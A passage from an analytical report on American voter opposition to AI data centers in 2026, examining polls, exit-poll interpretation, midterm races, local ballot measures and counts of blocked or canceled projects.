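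In the Climate Power survey, 76% of voters supported requiring data centers to cover the full cost of the energy and grid equipment they need. But the pollsters asked this after giving respondents more information about data centers, and few people would probably want to pay a technology company's costs themselves. Voters who support the rule might also still oppose a data center nearby once the rule is in place.

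Trump's other demand, that developers supply their own electricity, could reduce the effect on bills. In the Texas model, allowing new gas plants near data centers cut the increase in household costs from 1.64 to 0.92 cents per kilowatt-hour. Customers across the state would save money, but people living near the plants would get more pollution and noise. Voters in the Climate Power survey opposed a local data center with diesel or gas generators next to it by 18 points, twice the margin against a local data center in general.

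### Clean power and payments to communities

Clean power increased support for data centers. When the question didn't mention a power source, voters in the Climate Power survey opposed a data center in their community by 44% to 35%. When it specified clean energy instead of fossil fuels, supporters led by 31 points, a 40-point shift in the margin. With new wind and solar power, the lead was 39 points. Most rural voters in counties with disputed projects also supported a local data center powered by clean energy, though less strongly than voters overall.

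This shift suggests that many opponents are open to persuasion, but it probably overstates how many would change their minds about an actual project. Climate Power wants more wind and solar power, and America Is All In's *Poll Results* (2026), from another group that supports climate action, presents the same findings in nearly identical words. The question also framed clean energy as a choice between a good and a bad version of the same project. In a real dispute, opponents would also raise water, noise and land, and residents might doubt that a data center could run on wind and solar alone.

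Payments to communities, which Trump has also called for, could win some people over. The median answer in the National Security Institute's rebate survey was $10,000 per resident. Paying that to the 30,000 people within 10 miles of a data center in an area of average density would cost $300 million, about 2% of the $16 billion that Mother Jones gives as the cost of a data center under construction in Saline, Michigan. In a suburban area with ten times as many people, the payments would cost $3 billion, almost a fifth of the cost of a project that size, and would win over only about half of those who had not supported the data center.

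## From opposition in a poll to votes and blocked projects

CNBC's poll measured only whether voters opposed a data center within 10 miles of their homes. A voter who opposes one may still care little about the subject, vote for a candidate who wants more data centers, or never go to a town meeting to stop one. The midterms of November 3, 2026, and the year's many local disputes provide separate evidence of how much people cared, how they voted and what they did.

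### How much data centers mattered to voters

The largest survey of people who voted was the Voter Poll, which the research firm SSRS conducted for CNN, NBC, CBS, the Associated Press and other news organizations. According to Boston 25 News' *What to know about The AP Voter Poll*, SSRS planned to interview about 75,000 voters online and by phone before Election Day. It drew many of them at random from voter files but recruited others through internet advertising. On Election Day, interviewers planned to question about 25,000 more at polling places in 15 states.

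SSRS then weights the answers. For the 2025 elections, its last step was to match the sample to the final vote count (Agiesta, 2025, *What to know about exit polls and how they've changed*). This gives each party the right share of the sample but, like any weighting, can't correct for differences in opinion between people who answer and people who refuse.

*Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports a separate 2026 poll in which 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. That is 13 points more than in CNBC's poll, which asked a different question of all registered voters. But only 23% of voters in the separate poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called them a major factor. Even if everyone who chose "crucial" was an opponent, that group would make up only about 30% of opponents (23/76).

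Voters could also call several issues crucial, and they chose some others more often than data centers. *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (Boston 25 News, 2026) reports that about half chose government corruption and about half chose the cost of living. Roughly nine in ten said corruption was at least a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living (CBS News, 2026), compared with 56% for data centers. When voters had to name a single top issue, about four in ten chose the economy and three in ten chose the state of democracy.

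Many voters blame data centers for higher electricity bills, so a voter angry about a power bill could reasonably have called both data centers and the cost of living crucial. But the figures suggest that data centers were a secondary issue for most people.

### Why the exit poll does not show that data centers moved votes

CNN reported that voters who called data centers crucial backed Democratic House candidates by 66% to 31%. Democrats won the national House vote by about 14 points, so this group's 35-point margin was far larger than average. The margin among everyone else follows from the two figures:

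(14 − 0.23 × 35)/0.77 ≈ 8 points

Democrats would therefore have won even among voters who did not consider data centers crucial. If the "crucial" group had voted like everyone else, the national lead would have been 8 points instead of 14. That 6-point difference does not measure the effect of data centers, though, because many of these voters would have chosen a Democrat anyway. Opponents of data centers were more Democratic than other voters long before the election.

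People also explain their votes after the fact. A lifelong Democrat who had heard Democratic candidates attack data centers all fall could sincerely call the issue crucial to their vote, even if they had never considered voting Republican. *Voters rejected AI data centers in dozens of communities* (Trish, 2026) reports that 68% of Black voters, a heavily Democratic group, called data centers a major or crucial factor. Trish, a political scientist, warns that exit polls need careful interpretation.

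Republican voters are the better test of whether opposition to data centers changed votes, since it put them at odds with their party. Most of them opposed a data center in their area, yet they still voted predominantly for Republicans, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). An estimated 6% of Republican voters chose a Democrat, compared with 5% in 2024 (The National Memo's *Beyond Midterm's 'Blue Wave,' Voter Perceptions Of Both Parties Are Changing* (2026)). Few Republicans can have switched parties over data centers, though the issue may still have swayed independents or led some Republicans not to vote.

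The survey researchers writing in Talking Points Memo tried to separate the issue from party. In their August poll, opponents of local data centers planned to vote for Democratic House candidates by 48% to 25%. The link persisted when they compared people with similar party ties, ideology and demographic traits, though the article doesn't report how strong it was. This is better evidence than the exit poll, but in both cases anger at Trump could lead people to oppose the data centers he promotes and also to vote against his party. Comparing people with similar party ties doesn't rule this out, because two people who call themselves Republicans can feel very differently about him.

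The CBS, NBC, CNN and AP articles about the exit poll all used the same SSRS interviews, so they count as one survey rather than four. The outlets emphasized different things. CBS News (2026), for example, called the election "clearly a referendum on Mr. Trump". Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology policy group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that calling it a data center election was "wish-casting".

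### Voters who live next to a data center

If data centers change votes, the effect should be largest among people who live near them. In October, The Economist matched almost 150,000 respondents from its weekly YouGov survey with their nearest data center. Its article, reprinted in the Hindustan Times as *Data centres are turning Trump voters into Democrats*, compares people within 2 kilometers (about 1.2 miles) of a data center with the rest of the country.

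| | May 2026 | October 2026 | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned to vote Democratic, within 2 km | 54% | 61% | +7 |
| Planned to vote Democratic, nationwide | 53% | 55% | +2 |

People who live near data centers differ from other Americans. Many data centers are in suburbs, for instance, where voters may have been moving toward the Democrats for other reasons. The Economist therefore built a model to predict each person's vote from demographic traits, and found little difference between the two groups until May. The neighborhoods didn't change much in five months, so the result is hard to attribute to who lives where.

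Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, about 17% of those living within 2 kilometers planned to vote for a Democrat, compared with 6% elsewhere. Both figures leave out undecided and third-party voters. They also depend on people remembering and admitting how they voted in 2024, and The National Memo notes that people often misreport this when a president disappoints them.

Only a small part of the sample of 150,000 lives that close, and the article does not give the number, so the comparison is less precise than the total suggests. If there were 500 such people in each period, the margin of error on their seven-point rise would be about 6 points, which is more than the 5 points by which it exceeded the national trend. With 1,500, the margin would fall to about 3.5 points and the extra rise would be clear. The choice of 2 kilometers also matters, and the result would be much more convincing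 if it held at 1, 3 and 5 kilometers and faded with distance.

Many residents may not know about their local data center. In a February survey of 1,500 likely voters in battleground areas, 47% said they didn't know where local data centers were (Navigator Research's *Battleground Views On Utility Costs and Data Centers* (2026)). Awareness had probably grown by October. But the shift in votes could also have come mostly from campaigning about data centers rather than from living near one, since Democrats in several affected districts were advertising on the subject.

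The effect on the national result would be small in any case. If 5% of voters lived within 2 kilometers of a data center, and this raised the Democratic share among them by 5 points, the national Democratic share would rise by a quarter of a point. That could decide a very close House race in a district with many data centers, but not a 14-point national victory.

### Ohio, Texas and Pennsylvania

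Ohio's Senate election was the major race most closely tied to data centers. Sherrod Brown spent much of the campaign blaming Jon Husted for them and won 50% to 45.1%, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Husted had tried to limit the political damage with a bill that would make data center operators cover added electricity and water costs, TechRadar reported.

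Brown had other advantages. He raised far more money than Husted, and Ohio was the only close Senate race in which Democrats ran more broadcast television ads than Republicans (KJZZ, *Democrat Sherrod Brown wins Ohio Senate race*, 2026). He attacked Husted over a statehouse bribery scandal. Tariffs and high fuel prices hurt Republicans with rural and working-class voters. Most Ohio voters thought Husted was too supportive of Trump, according to NDTV's *Sherrod Brown Flips Senate Seat In Ohio For Democrats, Ousts Republican*.

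The national swing toward Democrats could explain Brown's win without any effect from data centers. The country swung by more than 15 points between Trump's narrow win in 2024 and the Democrats' 14-point House victory. Brown lost his 2024 race by just under 4 points and won this one by 5, a swing of about 9. He had less room to improve because he had run well ahead of his party in 2024. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, told FOX 2 Detroit that it was difficult to draw "a direct causal line" from the data center issue to candidates' defeats.

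In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised an immediate moratorium and called Abbott's own pause a moratorium "in name only". Nazzaro and Frazin report that the advocacy group Public Citizen found the state still issuing some permits, which supports her criticism. Voters who disliked data centers could choose between Abbott, who had long promoted them before changing his mind, and an opponent they may have found more believable. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign manager, thought Abbott might have done better if he had acted earlier and more firmly, but doubted that he would have won, given the size of the defeat.

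Governor Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania also changed his mind. After his Republican opponent criticized him for being too favorable to technology companies, Shapiro signed an executive order with new rules for data centers (Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026)). He won reelection by about 22 points, according to Pew Research Center. Both governors had reversed course, but only the Republican lost, which fits a national revolt against Trump's party better than one against data centers.

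Lists of winning candidates don't show whether supporting a moratorium helped them either. *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, an article by Slade, Stockton and colleagues from the advocacy outlet More Perfect Union, counts at least 47 people who won seats in Congress after supporting a national moratorium. Showing that the position helped would also require counting the supporters who lost, and comparing all the supporters with similar Democrats who took no position. Francesca Hong, for example, advocated a moratorium and lost the August Democratic primary for governor of Wisconsin by about 3,000 votes, according to Wisconsin Watch (2026).

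### Elections near proposed sites

Local races provide clearer evidence because a single project can dominate them. In Cave City, Kentucky, a developer wanted to build a 1.2-gigawatt data center. The city council voted 4–1 for a moratorium over the mayor's objections. One of the four then ran against the mayor on the issue and won by a wide margin. The council member who voted against the moratorium lost his seat. WVXU's *Data centers loomed large in local elections* (2026) describes similar results near proposed sites in Mercer, Simpson and Mason counties.

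Kentucky also had an exception in McCracken County, where Republican incumbent Craig Clymer won after welcoming a large data center. Holzman reports in *The Place Where a Candidate Promising to Do Less on Data Centers* that Clymer beat George Bray with more than 12,000 votes to about 7,600. Bray also supported the project but wanted more benefits for the neighboring city of Paducah. The result shows that voters will keep an official who brings in a data center, but it doesn't show how Clymer would have done against someone who wanted to stop it.

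Ballot measures come closest to a direct vote on the question in CNBC's poll. Counts of the November measures range from 41 to 47, partly because trackers disagree about what to include, but in every count voters approved nearly all of them. Slade and colleagues put the total at 265,967 votes, with 77% in favor of some restriction, not far from the 83% opposed among people who took a side in CNBC's poll. In the Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard, 76% and 77% voted for outright bans, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*.

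These places were not typical of the country. Residents usually petition for a vote because they expect a project or already have one. If at least 100 million people voted in the midterms, fewer than three in every thousand of them live in a place that held such a vote. Some measures only limited energy use or required public approval, so someone who would accept a well-regulated data center could vote for them.

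The one clear defeat for restrictions came in Harwood, North Dakota, where about 800 to 940 people live beside a data center under construction. Residents rejected the measure by 325 votes to 105. It would have required independent reviews and public hearings for any large future project and would not have stopped the current one, though headlines presented Harwood as the one town that said yes to data centers (Digi24's *Singurul oraș din SUA care a spus „da” centrelor de date AI*). Officials campaigned against the measure. One councilman feared the developer would remove its land from the city, which would then lose the tax revenue, according to The Straits Times' *Only one town out of dozens in US voted in favour*.

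### What people say they would do

In its May survey, Verasight also asked respondents which of several actions they would consider if someone proposed a data center in their community. People could choose more than one.

| Action | Against the project | For the project |
|---|---|---|
| Sign a petition | 40% | Not offered |
| Contact a local official | 28% | 10% |
| Speak at a local meeting | 26% | 9% |
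| Attend a protest | 20% | Not offered |
| Take no action | 38% (either side) | |

Opponents were almost three times as likely as supporters to consider contacting an official or speaking at a meeting. That ratio is smaller than the nearly five to one in CNBC's poll, so supporters may be few but are not especially passive.

Far fewer people would speak at a public meeting than say they would consider it. In an area of average density, roughly 23,000 of the 30,000 people within 10 miles are adults. By Verasight's figures, about 5,900 of them would consider speaking against a data center and 2,000 for one. If only one in fifty of those people did, a meeting would have about 120 opposing speakers and 40 supporting ones, making it unusually long for most town councils.

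### Counts of restrictions and canceled projects

Local governments were rapidly restricting data centers in 2026. Heatmap Pro counted more than 530 counties and municipalities that had limited or banned them, TechRadar reports. The Economist counted 409 moratoriums or similar measures that counties considered in the first eight months of the year, nearly seven times the total for all of 2025 (Hindustan Times' *How data centres became one of America's hottest political issues*). The two counts measure different things, since Heatmap Pro's includes cities and towns but only places that acted, while The Economist's covers only counties and includes proposals that failed.

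A restriction does not always stop a project. Some places adopt one before any developer has shown interest, and many moratoriums last only six months or a year while officials write new rules.

Counts of blocked projects vary even more:

| Tracker | What it counts | Period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects blocked or delayed amid local opposition | January–March 2026 | At least 75, worth about $130 billion |
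| Heatmap Pro | Projects canceled after local opposition | 2025 | At least 25 |
| Industrial Info | All canceled or delayed projects | Construction due to start 2025–2027 | 186, worth about $98 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) has the most widely quoted figure. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, relies on media reports, legal filings, social media and other public documents, according to WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025). Its author acknowledges that a building boom produces more disputes even if people are no more hostile. More media coverage also makes disputes easier to find.

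The $130 billion includes both blocked and delayed projects. Many of the delayed projects may still go ahead, so the figure is not the amount of spending that opponents prevented. From April to June 2025, for example, 9 of the 17 projects in Data Center Watch's count were only delayed. One was a $17 billion development near Atlanta that a 180-day moratorium had put on hold.

Heatmap Pro's narrower count of cancellations rose from 6 in 2024 to at least 25 in 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). Those 25 projects would have used at least 4.7 gigawatts. For 2026, Mother Jones (2026) cites a Heatmap figure of more than $260 billion in canceled projects by October. Of the 186 projects that Industrial Info lists, about 132 were canceled and 54 on hold, but the total is not limited to projects that faced opposition.

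Many data centers run late for reasons other than local opposition. The research firm Sightline Climate estimated in February that 30% to 50% of the 140 projects due to open in 2026 would be late or never open. Hiar (2026), in *Data center construction delays grow*, reports that the causes included limited power supplies and shortages of grid equipment as well as opposition. These causes are hard to separate, because a developer who can't get electricity for four years has little reason to keep fighting residents and may blame whichever problem is less embarrassing.

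A developer can also move a canceled project elsewhere. Harwood's mayor said the data center would almost certainly have gone to neighboring Fargo if he had not signed a confidentiality agreement with the developer. The number of cancellations therefore doesn't measure how much computing capacity the country loses.

### How a minority can stop a project

A developer who wants to build on farmland usually needs the local government to rezone it or grant a special permit. Planning officials review the application, residents speak at a public hearing, and then a council or county board votes. On a seven-member council, four votes against can end the project. Members know that the residents who spoke will probably remember the vote at the next election, and that many who said nothing will have forgotten it.

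People with strong feelings have much more influence on local decisions than on a poll, because those who only mildly dislike data centers stay home. The village of DeForest, Wisconsin, dropped a proposed data center after public opposition, according to Wisconsin Watch. The council of St. Joseph County, Indiana, rejected one after what Heatmap called "very vocal water concerns".

Opponents can also win after losing the vote. Prince William County in Virginia approved zoning changes for a very large development called the Digital Gateway, but residents and a battlefield preservation group sued. In March 2026 a state appeals court upheld a ruling that the changes were invalid, and both data center companies gave up. The county had spent more than $1.7 million defending the project in court, according to the University of Florida. A lawsuit like this can succeed without majority support, but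 it requires money, a few plaintiffs with the right to sue and a mistake by the county.

Opposition can also come too late to stop a project. Construction in Harwood began less than a month after residents learned of the data center, which left them little time to organize. They gathered 91 signatures in three days, more than twice the number needed for a ballot measure, but by then the measure could affect only future projects.

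### When a local majority is not enough

American towns and counties get their powers from their states, so a state can take away a local government's right to refuse a data center. The AI Now Institute's *Local Interventions* explains that some local governments already cannot ban data centers outright. Officials in Hood County, Texas, rejected a six-month moratorium after a state senator urged the attorney general to intervene, according to Fortune (2026).

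Developers can also sue, as the company behind the Cave City project did over the moratorium there. In Pulaski County, Arkansas, a government lawyer warned that a one-year moratorium might be illegal, then resigned over the angry reaction. The county instead required special permits and set rules on energy use, but a developer still sued it in federal court, Holzman reports. In Emporia, Kansas, residents voted for a 10-year moratorium while the city was waiting for a court to decide whether the vote was legal.

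State legislators can also protect local decisions. A Kentucky bill to uphold local rules on where data centers can go passed the state House by a wide majority in 2026, then stalled in the Senate after the largest private utility company opposed it. Its Republican sponsor plans to introduce a stronger version in 2027, according to WVXU.

A community has less control over federal land, because local zoning generally does not bind the federal government on its own property. The McCracken County data center will probably be the first built on federal land. Bray proposed a community benefits agreement there, which a local government can still seek when it has little power to block a project.
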